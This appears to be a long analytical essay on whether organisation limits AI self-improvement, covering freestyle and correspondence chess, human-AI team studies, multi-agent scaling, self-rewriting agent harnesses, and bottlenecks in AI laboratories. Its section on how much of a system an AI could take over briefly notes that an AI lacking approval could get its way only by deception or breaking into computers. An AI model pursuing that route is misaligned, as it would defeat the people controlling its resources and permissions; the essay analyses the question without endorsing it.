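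Steven Cramton, rated 1685, and Zackary Stephen, rated just under 1400, won a freestyle chess tournament using three ordinary computers, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). Some of their opponents were rated about 1,000 points higher. Without computers, a player that far behind should score about one point in every 300 games. In the final they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who also had computers and a partner rated above 2600. Two Hydra machines, which ran on 16 and 32 processors with special chess hardware, had gone out before the quarter-finals (ChessBase, *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament*, 2005).

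The winners described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked up to three candidate moves, either from experience or because their chess programs (engines) agreed on them. They divided the moves between them, analysed each in depth, then looked at the promising lines together and compared the engines' evaluations. They knew how each engine evaluated different types of position, and they tried to compensate for the "horizon effect", an engine's tendency to miss whatever lies beyond the depth it has calculated. Sometimes they overruled the engines. In the decisive game, almost every engine preferred a small pawn move on move 23, but they moved the queen instead because they thought it would drive their opponent's queen to a worse square.

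Kasparov, who had started this kind of contest, later concluded that weak players with machines and a good procedure could beat strong players with machines and a worse one. That is a fair reading of the result, but the final was decided by one win and three draws. The win also came from an opening that Stephen had tried out in hundreds of computer games, so preparation mattered as well as procedure at the board. Dobrov's team had stronger human players, but both teams had engines, and by 2005 the humans may no longer have been the most important part of a team.

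### When the engines improved

Two years later, ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reported that a 32-processor computer playing on its own had come first in the main stage of the sixth freestyle event, which had 112 participants. People still had a role after that, since ChessBase named people as the champions of other events, including the seventh.

*Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared the same players' results in ordinary chess, in "centaur" chess, where people play with engines, and in engine chess, where people only choose and tune the engines. Skill at ordinary chess predicted results only in ordinary chess. In the other two, players differed persistently in how well they worked with engines, but this skill was unrelated, or even negatively related, to their chess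 ability.

Engine quality didn't predict results either, because everybody could get a good engine. Engines could still have contributed a lot, since a component that hardly varies can't explain differences in results, as with skill in the studies of human groups. Competitive results can therefore make the human part look more important than it is, because it is the part that still varies.

Correspondence chess provides a longer record. Players take days over each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation allows engines. The Correspondence Chess League of America (CCLA) has counted the drawn games in the first 32 world championship finals, and *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) gives the figures for the 33rd.

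| World final | Played | Games drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–53 | 26% |
| 10th | 1978–84 | 43% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 54% |
| 22nd | 2007–10 | 59% |
| 25th | 2009–13 | 75% |
| 28th | 2013–17 | 85% |
| 30th | 2017–19 | 93% |
| 32nd | 2020–22 | 88% |
| 33rd | 2022–25 | 93% |

In the 33rd final, the only games with a winner were ten against the former champion Aleksandr Dronov, who died during the event. The other 16 players drew all 120 games against one another, and ten of them shared the title.

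Draws became more common well before engines were any good, so engines can't explain the whole rise. But the winners' accounts suggest that the human share of the work did shrink. Leonardo Ljubicic, who won the 28th final, told an interviewer quoted by The Washington Times (2016) that success depended on having the patience to "feed the computer with more good ideas than your opponent". Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, written after he had won the 32nd, describes such an idea from one of his older games. The engines of the time favoured a line that left White a pawn up in a drawn endgame. Edwards found another move that led to a winning endgame, too far ahead for the engines to calculate.

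Edwards thinks that engines based on neural networks have closed most of these gaps. In his final, he won only two more games than he lost, and one of those wins came from a clerical error. In another game, he spent 37 moves coaxing his opponent into one pawn advance, then gave up the plan because the next step would have broken the rule against 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, and the game was drawn. Human taste can now do harm, and Edwards warns in American Chess Magazine (2023) that a player who insists on a favourite defence risks losing with it.

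These results don't prove that people now add nothing. Two teams that each include a useful person would also draw if neither made a mistake, since most experts think that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Results would therefore stay flat even if the engines became a hundred times stronger. The engines reached this limit, which is set by chess itself, although their human partners had not improved. Slow human partners therefore don't always hold a machine back, and sometimes the machine becomes able to do as well without them.

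### People who overrule the machine

Chess players choose to work with engines because they want to win. In many workplaces, people and machines are paired less deliberately, and the team often does worse than its better member would alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together, and the researchers compared the combination with whichever did better alone. The average effect was a Hedges' *g* of −0.23, as quoted by the marketing site Martech Zone. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. Assuming bell curves of equal width, −0.23 means a typical combination would score below about 59 per cent of the better partner's scores alone.

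Martech Zone also describes this as doing worse than "either working alone", which is a misreading, because a combination can do better than the person alone and still do worse than the AI alone. A company that wants to help its staff may be satisfied with that result, but comparing the combination with the person alone is the wrong way to decide whether the staff should be involved.

The average also covers very different cases. According to MIT Sloan, combinations were most promising in tasks where people outperformed the AI and in tasks that involved creating content. When the AI outperformed people, giving a person the final decision tended to make results worse. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) cites an experiment on spotting fake reviews in which the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time.

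A better AI makes the human partner's job harder. Suppose an AI judges 100 reviews and gets 73 right, and a person overrules it on 20. If the person picks those 20 at random, the AI was probably right on about 15 of them, and the number of correct answers falls to about 64. Overruling helps only if more than half of the overruled answers were wrong. A person who knew exactly where the AI failed could raise the score to 93.

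A stronger AI that gets 95 right makes only five mistakes, so a person who still overrules it 20 times turns at least 15 right answers into wrong ones, and the team can score at most 85. The person is no worse at spotting fake reviews than before, but overruling the AI 20 times, which could have added 20 points with the old AI, now lowers the score by at least ten. To avoid lowering the score, the person has to overrule the AI much less often and choose the cases much better.

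In Steiner's terms this is a disjunctive task, and the group fails to recognise its best member. The group could avoid the loss by following the AI, so the unchanged human part doesn't limit what the machine can do, but it does keep the group's performance down for as long as people insist on deciding. However, the experiments don't follow one task as its AI improves, and they ended only a few months after the release of GPT-4. They are better evidence about how people use machine advice than about how much current models gain from human partners.

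### Teams of language models

In this field, an *agent* is a language model that repeatedly takes an action, such as searching the web or running a program, reads the result and decides what to do next. A team of agents can be made up entirely of copies of the same model, which makes it much easier to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the organisation.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, did this with 260 combinations of model, task and organisation. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, six sets of test tasks, and five arrangements: a single agent; several agents working separately, with a program joining their answers; a team with a leading agent that handed out the work and checked it; a team that debated; and a team with both a leader and some debate. All five had the same tools, instructions and total reasoning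 budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt. The last two columns show the relative change in success rate from the single agent to the best and worst kinds of team.

| Tasks | Single agent succeeds | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Command-line work | 34% | +2% | −19% |
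| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing software faults | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis divides well among agents. One can read the regulatory news while another goes through a company's filings and a third looks at its operations, and the leader combines their findings. Crafting a wall in Minecraft takes three steps: looking up the recipe, putting the stone in the grid and crafting. Assigning separate agents to the recipe, the inventory and the crafting mostly added messages for them to read, which left less of the fixed budget for thinking. Across all the tasks and kinds of team, the average effect was almost zero (−0.3 per cent).

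How the models were organised mattered a great deal on some tasks, and on financial analysis it could matter more than using a better model. Working alone, Google's models succeeded on 28 per cent of the financial tasks and OpenAI's on 46.5 per cent. Teams with a leader reached 74 per cent with Google's models and 79 per cent with OpenAI's. Switching from Google's models to OpenAI's therefore added 18.5 percentage points for a single agent but only five for a team. These figures are rough, because the companies' scores don't average out to the overall score for that kind of team, but the gaps are large.

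Kim and colleagues also conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45 per cent of the tasks. If they are right, organisation should matter less as models improve. The table seems to support them, since the best kind of team helped on all three tasks below 45 per cent and on only one of the three above it. But Minecraft is a bad task to divide whatever the success rate, and six tasks are too few to separate the effect of how well a task divides from the effect of a strong single agent. On financial analysis, a single agent using OpenAI's models was already slightly above the supposed threshold, and a team still raised the success rate by 70 per cent.

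The statistics are also weaker than the conclusion suggests. The term that measures whether extra agents help less when a single agent does well is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for the relationship between results on the same set of tasks. The term that remains significant shows only that teams tend to do well where single agents do well. Better support comes from two sets of tasks where the 45 per cent rule was right for 15 of 16 pairings of model and task set, though each set contained only 20 tasks. The idea is plausible, but the 45 per cent figure shouldn't be assumed to hold everywhere.

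More capable models did better in all five arrangements, and the gains from capability neither accelerated nor faded over the range tested. This result is less surprising, but it matters more for the argument about limits. The critics of an intelligence explosion are right that organisation can determine whether a system succeeds or fails, but in these tests better models still improved the system.

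Those comparisons upgraded every member of the team at once. Kim and colleagues also upgraded only some members, using the web research tasks. For all three companies' models, teams with a weak leader and strong workers did better than teams with a strong leader and weak workers. With Anthropic's models, teams with a weak leader and strong workers also beat a team whose members were all strong, scoring 42 per cent against 32 per cent, though on 100 tasks that difference could be due to chance. Still, for all three companies' models, the gain depended on which component improved, as it did on the bridge of the Palau.

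Adding more agents is the other way to strengthen a team, but the extra work of coordinating them soon outweighs the benefit. A team of Gemini 2.0 Flash agents did best with seven members, while a debating team of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked with fewer. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found something similar in building web applications. The number of tokens used per agent fell until there were about eight agents and then rose, though token use doesn't measure how good the applications were. Both results also depend on agents communicating as they do now, by writing messages for one another to read, and a better method could change the best team size.

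### Agents that rewrite their own harness

People designed all of those teams. A more direct test of self-improvement is to let the agent redesign its own *harness*, the software around an AI model that gives it tools, memory and a working procedure. The model stays the same, so any gain has to come from how the system is organised.

The Self-Taught Optimizer, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues presented in 2023, was an early example. It began as a simple harness, a short program that prompted a language model for better versions of a piece of code and kept the best one. The researchers then gave the program its own code to improve. With GPT-4, the rewritten program became better at improving other programs, partly because the model proposed well-known search methods. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the same procedure made the program worse.

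The Darwin Gödel Machine followed in 2025. It is named after the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003 and which would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was useful. Such proofs are rarely available for real software, so the Darwin Gödel Machine runs tests instead. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that it keeps an archive of coding agents and grows a branching tree of new versions from them. It can therefore return to an older agent if a promising line stops improving.

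Its success rate at fixing real software faults rose from 20 to 50 per cent. Since the model was frozen, it must have been capable of most of the extra work from the start, but the original harness did not bring this out. Anyone who had called 20 per cent "the model's ability" would have understated it by more than half. The rise may somewhat overstate the improvement, because the search keeps the agents that score best on the test, and some will score well by luck or by fitting those particular tasks.

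Successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine address two of its weaknesses. First, the agent that codes best isn't necessarily the one that will have the best descendants, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine tries to judge each agent by all the versions descended from it. Second, the Darwin Gödel Machine can't change the routine that writes its instructions for self-improvement. People wrote that routine for coding, and *Hyperagents* (2026) points out that this limits how well the system can improve itself in other fields. A hyperagent can rewrite that routine too. The fixed routine is a bottleneck in the strict sense, but it is a design choice that other designers could change.

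The frozen model looks like a harder limit. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) notes that the system isn't completely closed, because the environment can still supply new information, such as test results. But the model itself doesn't learn when the harness is rewritten, so new information lasts only if the harness stores it.

Replacing an agent's model with a stronger one tests whether its harness is useful beyond the model it was developed with. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the best agent from the Huxley-Gödel Machine fixed 57 per cent of the faults on a standard test after its model was replaced by GPT-5, matching the best agents designed by hand. The harness evidently wasn't useful only with its original model. The comparison also suggests that the automatic search had caught up with human designers but not clearly passed them.

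Some researchers now change both the model and the harness. *HELIX* (2026) proposes a cycle in which the two improve together, and each round starts from the new versions of both. This makes sense if some gains require changing both, and there is reason to expect that some do.

Suppose a harness lets a model try a task ten times, with a reliable test that recognises a correct answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is

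1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance with ten attempts | Gain from the harness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.9 points |
| 10% | 65% | 55 points |
| 90% | almost 100% | 10 points |

The harness is nearly useless with the weakest model. Moving from the first row to the second adds about ten points without the harness and 64 with it, so the model and the harness are complements over this range. Moving from the second row to the third adds 80 points without the harness but only 35 with it, so there they are partial substitutes. The middling model with a harness can also beat a better model without one, provided the better model succeeds less than 65 per cent of the time.

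Real attempts aren't independent, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes, and a reliable test is often the hardest thing to build. Even so, the table suggests why the finding that coordination helps less as models improve may hold for any fixed set of tasks but not for the work people give to models. A model in the third row on today's tasks will be in the second or first row on harder ones. Human partners eventually had little to add to chess engines because chess never gets harder. But research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, so the way it is organised may continue to matter however good the models become.

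## What counts as a single AI, and how much of the system it can take over

A team of ten agents can run on ten copies of the same model. That team could count as ten AIs or as one, and the claim that no single AI could rapidly improve itself depends heavily on which count we use.

### Five meanings of "a single AI"

A language model's abilities come from its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. An *instance* is one run of those weights, with its own text to work on. Developers can run many instances at once and combine several models in a *fleet*.

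| "A single AI" | What it includes | What it still needs to build a better AI |
|---|---|---|
| One set of weights | A file of numbers | Everything, since a file does nothing until a computer runs it |
| One running instance | The weights, a computer and the text in front of it | Tools, other workers, chips for training, permission |
| A model with its harness | An instance with tools, memory and a working procedure | Other workers, chips for training, permission |
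| Many copies of one model | Thousands of instances working at once | Chips for training, results of experiments, permission |
| A developer's whole fleet | All its models and copies, with shared tools and records | New chips, electricity, money, whatever people still do |

For one instance, the claim is almost trivially true. It is much less obvious for a fleet of instances, which may include most of the workers in the laboratory. Chollet based his denial that future AIs could build something greater than themselves on a comparison with one person. An instance is the closest match to a person, but a model can become a staff of 10,000 overnight if its developer has enough computers, which no person can do.

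The opposite mistake is just as easy. If a fleet could redesign itself, it wouldn't follow that a copy on somebody's laptop could.

### When a collective counts as one

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to one of the book's chapters. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects, and it improves if it gains members or organises them better. A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual work that people in practice can't do at all, much as people can do things that other animals can't.

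Each form is best at different tasks, but Bostrom thinks any of them could eventually build the others. A large enough collective could design a faster mind, for example. On this view, an AI that consists of many parts isn't necessarily any less powerful.

Not every collective is a single actor. A company pursues common goals and has ways to settle disagreements, but the companies in a market mostly don't. Even a company can be slow compared with its members. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a large shop. An employee can try to stop the thief, but no faster than anyone else could, because the company worked out its response months earlier when it wrote the rules.

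Copies of one model could find it easier to act together, since they start with the same training and may be able to share memories. They can still work at cross-purposes if they have different instructions or have read different things. How far they amount to one actor therefore depends on how they are organised as well as on their weights.

### A society inside one model

Even one instance may contain something like a group. Reasoning models write out their working at length, in what is called a reasoning trace, before they answer. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with closely related ordinary models on 8,262 problems. The study used another AI model to search the traces for signs of conversation, such as questions with answers, changes of perspective and disagreements.

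After adjusting for trace length, DeepSeek-R1's traces were about 34 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart's to contain questions with answers, and 21 points more likely to contain a change of perspective. *A closer look at the societies of thought paper*, an independent commentary, estimates from the charts that the reasoning models averaged 2.9 distinct perspectives per trace and the ordinary models 1.4.

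The judging model might have reported voices that weren't there, so Kim and colleagues tested it on human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the true numbers. The model can evidently estimate how many people are speaking in a transcript, but that doesn't prove that a trace with three apparent voices comes from three separate sources.

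The researchers tested causation with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. In a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, they found a feature of internal activity that tends to appear with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". Amplifying this feature raised accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent and made the model produce more conversation and check its results more.

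The effect is striking, but *A closer look* points out that the feature might improve reasoning and produce conversation separately. Suppressing the feature lowered accuracy only to 23.8 per cent. Accuracy might have fallen further if conversation were the main source of the model's ability, though suppression may have left much of the conversation in place.

A training experiment gives better evidence. The researchers first showed small models worked solutions to the same problems, written as either dialogues or monologues, and then rewarded them for correct answers in the right format. Both models learned faster with dialogues. After 40 steps of the reward training, one model had reached 38 per cent accuracy with dialogues and 28 per cent with monologues, though the two versions ended with almost the same accuracy. With the second model, the dialogue version was still far ahead at step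 150, at 40 per cent against 18.

Kim and colleagues write that social behaviours account for the reasoning models' accuracy advantage. According to *A closer look*, Kim and colleagues' own statistical analysis attributes only about 20 per cent of the advantage to those behaviours. Kambhampati, Stechly and colleagues argue in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that treating models' intermediate text, or traces, as human-like thought is dangerous. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether a trace is a discussion in a simulated group or one mind's simulation of a discussion.

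Either way, one instance of one model wrote it. If good reasoning needs an argument between perspectives, a single AI can apparently provide both sides. But the voices share the same weights and evidence, so they can't add information that the model lacks, whereas a real colleague may have read a different book or seen a different experiment.

### Running the whole bridge

Hutchins's criticism of classical AI contains an argument that distributed cognition does not limit what AI can do. If symbol systems are poor models of a mind but good models of a whole sociocultural system, then a machine running such a symbol system should reproduce the ability of the whole sociocultural system.

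Position fixing is a simple example. Suppose a chart puts a lighthouse 3 miles east and 5 miles north of some reference point, and a tower 1 mile east and 6 miles north. If the ship is *x* miles east and *y* miles north of that point, a bearing θ to a landmark at (*a*, *b*) means that

*a* − *x* = (*b* − *y*) × tan θ

If the lighthouse bears 45 degrees, then 3 − *x* = 5 − *y*, because the tangent of 45 degrees is 1. If the tower bears due north, then *x* = 1, so *y* = 3. A program can solve these equations almost instantly, doing the work of the plotter, the protractor and the pencil.

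Hutchins suggests that people, too, can come to do in their heads some of what they used to do with a tool. Once they have learned to work with the tool, they may learn to imagine both the tool and their handling of it, and can then do some of the work without it.

But a program reproduces only what its model includes. These equations have no term for compass error, so a faulty compass would lead to a precise but wrong position. The crew that lost its gyrocompass found the missing term while handling the protractor loosely. Hutchins argues that such formally irrelevant variation may help people adapt when a routine breaks down. A programmer could have the computer add the same angle to all three bearings and check whether the triangle shrinks, but it is harder to build a machine that copes with faults its programmers never thought of.

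Ships now mostly find their position by satellite. A receiver times signals from at least four satellites to calculate its three coordinates and the error of its own clock. An electronic chart then displays the position continuously. The receiver replaces the sailors who took and plotted bearings, but it depends on atomic clocks in orbit and on ground stations that track the satellites. The system that finds the ship's position has become larger, although fewer of its parts are on the ship. To take over such a tool completely, an AI would have to be able to maintain and replace it as well as use it.

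New equipment can also create a new weak point. In August 2017 the US destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The crew could move control of the steering and throttles between touch-screen stations. When the captain saw the helmsman struggling to manage both, he ordered another sailor to take the throttles, but the crew accidentally transferred the steering too. The helmsman thought the steering had failed, though it still worked from the other station. When the crew tried to slow the ship, they at first slowed only one of its two propellers, which helped turn it into the tanker's path.

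The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the Navy's poor oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures on the bridge. It also found that a backup steering mode contributed by letting one station take control from another unintentionally. The equipment made it easy to divide the work in a new way, but the crew now had to keep track of which station was steering. An AI that took over only some of the steering, throttle and lookout work could add another handover like this. One that did all three jobs would avoid that handover, but it would have to be reliable at each of them.

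One accident doesn't show that touch screens made ships less safe overall. The Navy could also retrain its crews and go back to physical throttles, so even a serious new weak point doesn't have to be permanent.

### Other workers

An AI takes over people's work most directly by running more copies of itself. This requires enough chips and a way to divide the work and combine the results. The copies are already trained, which is a large advantage over hiring, but they tend to make the same mistakes.

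Suppose three judges are each right 70 per cent of the time and decide by majority. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 78 per cent of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, it is right only 70 per cent of the time, however many judges there are. Communication can make shared mistakes more likely. *When Models Choose the Question* (2026) cites research in which groups of models developed collective biases, and other work that links dense communication to settling too early on scientific ideas. A developer could give the copies different training, sources or tools, but would need to know which differences are useful.

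The history of science offers only disputed evidence that extra workers add little. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* claimed that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and blamed poor organisation. Another, who had worked on graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick), replied that the first experiments were simple and the later ones extremely hard. He also doubted that science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s.

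His question is a good one, because total output can stay flat while every extra scientist still helps, if the problems get harder at the same time. Which explanation is right matters for copies of an AI, because better communication between them might fix bad organisation but wouldn't make the remaining experiments simple.

### Culture and a game with a perfect simulator

Chalmers proposes building culture into the AI. The easiest part of this is training data, through which an AI can take over much of accumulated culture. But the data contain mainly what people wrote down or recorded, so they leave out a lot of manual skill and many unpublished failed experiments. To take over culture completely, an AI would need to obtain this knowledge or rediscover it.

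The board game Go shows that rediscovery can be very fast. Human masters learn from stronger players and from centuries of recorded games. AlphaGo, the program that beat leading professionals, also started from a large collection of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, passed human players in three days without using any human games, as Yudkowsky stresses in the MIRI reply.

DeepMind, the company that built AlphaGo Zero, reported that the system played about 4.9 million games against itself in three days. A professional who played three games a day would need nearly 4,500 years to play as many. AlphaGo Zero could produce its own experience because a computer can simulate Go perfectly. A short program can list every legal move and identify the winner, and losing a simulated game has almost no consequences.

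Few other fields have a simulator like that. A program that designs drugs can't find out whether one is safe by checking it against a short list of rules. Yudkowsky argues that civilisation also taught itself by a kind of self-play, since it had no teacher. He is right, and this shows that general knowledge can grow without one. But civilisation had to test its ideas in the real world, where a harvest takes months. AlphaGo Zero's speed is therefore good evidence about fields with fast and accurate tests, but weak evidence about others.

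### Experiments and permission

To take over physical experiments, an AI would need instruments, materials and robots or people to handle them. It could then run more experiments in parallel and choose them better, but cells would still take time to grow. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that can design proteins to order, builds its own biological machinery from them, and so no longer needs most of the human economy. Such an AI would escape many outside bottlenecks, but it would probably have to test its early designs first in laboratories that people run. The example describes how this dependence might end, but not how long that would take.

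An AI can't acquire authority and trust just by being good at the work. It might plan a training run better than any manager, but whoever controls the money and computers still has to approve the plan or let the AI approve it. People may first want years of good results, an audit, or a change in the law. Without that approval, an AI could get its way only by deception or by breaking into the computers, and whether a break-in worked would depend on how well people guard them.

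A company can also transfer authority much faster than it can expand a factory. It could delegate a whole class of decisions to an AI in an afternoon, so the need for authority may delay an AI for decades or hardly at all.

### A plural intelligence explosion

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) accept in their *Science* essay *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that AI may become radically more powerful, but they call the idea of one giant mind improving itself "almost certainly wrong". They expect billions of people and eventually trillions of AI agents to form a new kind of society, with intelligence "growing like a city".

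As part of their evidence, they argue that earlier jumps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, such as larger primate groups, language and writing. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand their role in the whole economy, yet the accounting system worked. This is a strong argument that organisation matters. But no scribe could copy his trained brain or make it run faster, so better organisation was one of the few ways to progress quickly. We therefore can't infer from this history whether copying or speeding up would work for machines.

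The other evidence from Evans and colleagues is also compatible with a concentrated explosion. The societies of thought appeared inside individual models. They also describe agents that split into copies, give the copies separate tasks and recombine the results. If all the copies belong to one developer and work towards one goal, control is concentrated even though the system has many parts. Bostrom would call such a system a collective superintelligence if it were capable enough. Evans and colleagues note that a corporation already has a single legal standing although it consists of many people.

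Evans and colleagues add that an institution such as a court depends more on well-defined roles, like judge and jury, than on who fills them. If so, copies of one model could fill most of the roles. This would probably be a bad idea, and Evans and colleagues want AI systems to check one another because no single concentration of intelligence should regulate itself. That aim is sensible, but the checks would be unnecessary if the social nature of intelligence already prevented such concentrations.

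Ruling out a concentrated intelligence explosion would require evidence that a mixed society of people and independently owned AIs will always improve much faster than one developer's fleet. Such a society might do so because it is more diverse, but Evans and colleagues don't measure the size of this advantage. They also warn that fear of a single giant mind leads to policies against something that may never exist. But a rule about how much computing power one developer may control would matter just as much for a million cooperating copies as for a single giant mind.

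In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, a reply on his blog, Holme (2026) objects that groups also produce collective stupidity. He suggests, without claiming to know, that it may now roughly cancel out collective intelligence, in which case neither people nor AI agents would get much further. Better ways of organising agents could change the balance.

Holme's more useful suggestion is to stop arguing from analogies with human society, because future AI agents may not resemble people. This weakens the historical case for a plural explosion and, equally, any attempt to infer a limit on AI from a ship's crew.

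## Bottlenecks when AI research is done by a whole laboratory

Like the bridge of the Palau, an AI laboratory has no part that could do the job alone. Researchers propose a change to a model, AI agents write much of the code, chips run the experiments, colleagues check the results, and somebody approves the next training run. If AI ever improves itself quickly, it will probably do so through a system like this, so a claim about limits has to be true of the whole laboratory and not just the model.

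Treating the laboratory as the unit doesn't rule out an explosion. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) gives equations for the whole research system instead of an isolated agent. In these equations, a better model makes later research more productive, but only after a delay, and the laboratory may lose part of the potential gain.

### Four conditions for a bottleneck

A slow component seriously holds back self-improvement only if it meets four conditions:

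1. The laboratory needs it to build a better model.
2. It doesn't improve as the models improve.
3. The laboratory can't replace it or manage with less of it.
4. It takes up a large share of the work.

The first three conditions have to stay true throughout the forecast. The fourth can become true later, because a step that takes little time today will take a growing share of the total time as everything else speeds up. A component that meets all four conditions limits the rate of progress, but it needn't limit how far AI can eventually go.

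The philosopher David Thorstad has used bottlenecks to argue against an intelligence explosion without relying on any theory of cognition. AI progress needs several components at once, and if one of them improves slowly, it will hold back the rest. His argument is better than the inference from distributed cognition, but it still needs evidence that a particular component will keep improving slowly.

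The laboratory needs all the components in this table, so they differ only in the other conditions.

| Component | Does it improve with the models? | Can the laboratory replace it or use less? |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for experiments | Indirectly, as better models earn money for chips | Disputed |
| Data | Partly | Partly |
| Review of code and results | Yes, if AI does the reviewing | Yes, at an unknown cost in quality |
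| Research judgement | Apparently | Not yet |
| Permission to proceed | No, and it may get slower | Only if whoever gives it agrees |

Data is hard to judge as a bottleneck because laboratories publish so little about it. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no estimates of what laboratories spend on data. They cite one researcher who argues that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data. Better filtering of training text looks like a one-time gain. But AI systems could help build the practice tasks used in later training, in which case the supply of data would improve as the models do.

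### Computing power

For *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have responded by buying far more computing power per researcher. Whitfill and Wu used the companies' actual response to estimate the elasticity of substitution, and got 2.58. At that elasticity, a company would use about six times as much computing power per researcher if its relative price halved, and an intelligence explosion driven by better software looks possible.

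The second estimate counts experiments instead of raw computing power. Researchers may have to test their ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, and those models keep growing. If the price of computing power halves while the largest models come to need five times as much of it, each full-size experiment costs 2.5 times as much. Measured this way, experiments became more expensive relative to staff, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that they couldn't do without them. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

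The second estimate is very weak evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for the computing power that companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what those companies used for training. Under that assumption, the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed, so the estimate can't show how companies respond to changes in that number. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong.

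Whitfill and Wu's ratio is also doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its 2024 research and development computing power for final training runs and 90 per cent for experiments. If the ratio is wrong by the same factor every year, neither elasticity estimate changes, but if the true ratio changed over time, both could be wrong.

The first estimate uses better data but has a different problem. It changed completely when the equation also accounted for the size of the largest models, which shouldn't happen if raw computing power is the right thing to measure. These 27 observations are therefore weak evidence about whether computing power is a bottleneck.

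In reply to the compute objection, Tom Davidson and others at Forethought argue that more capable AI researchers could choose better experiments and learn more from small ones, so a laboratory could use less computing power. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence mixed, because it is unclear whether experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

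Computing power also isn't fixed. Cunningham and colleagues use an Epoch AI estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If that growth continued and a laboratory kept its share of the chips, it would have about a third more computing power after three months and 36 times as much after three years. A shortage of chips is therefore a much better objection to an explosion that takes months than to one that takes years.

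Laboratories also choose how to divide their chips between experiments and AI workers. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI evidently thinks this extra AI labour is worth giving up some experiments for. But the share probably started out tiny, so it could still be small.

### Code that waits for a reviewer

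The evidence on review is better, although most of it comes from ordinary software companies. Programmers usually submit their changes as *pull requests*, which a colleague checks before merging them into the main program. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told his engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026.

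Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. That increase includes the effects of whatever else changed at the company. The researchers prefer an estimate of 1.46, which compares developers with their own earlier records and removes changes that affected everybody in the same month. Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting up their work, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

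The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Once the target was in place, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer than comparable ones to get from the first human review to merging. This delay is consistent with human review being a bottleneck. But the company then replaced much of its human review with AI review, so human review did not meet the third condition.

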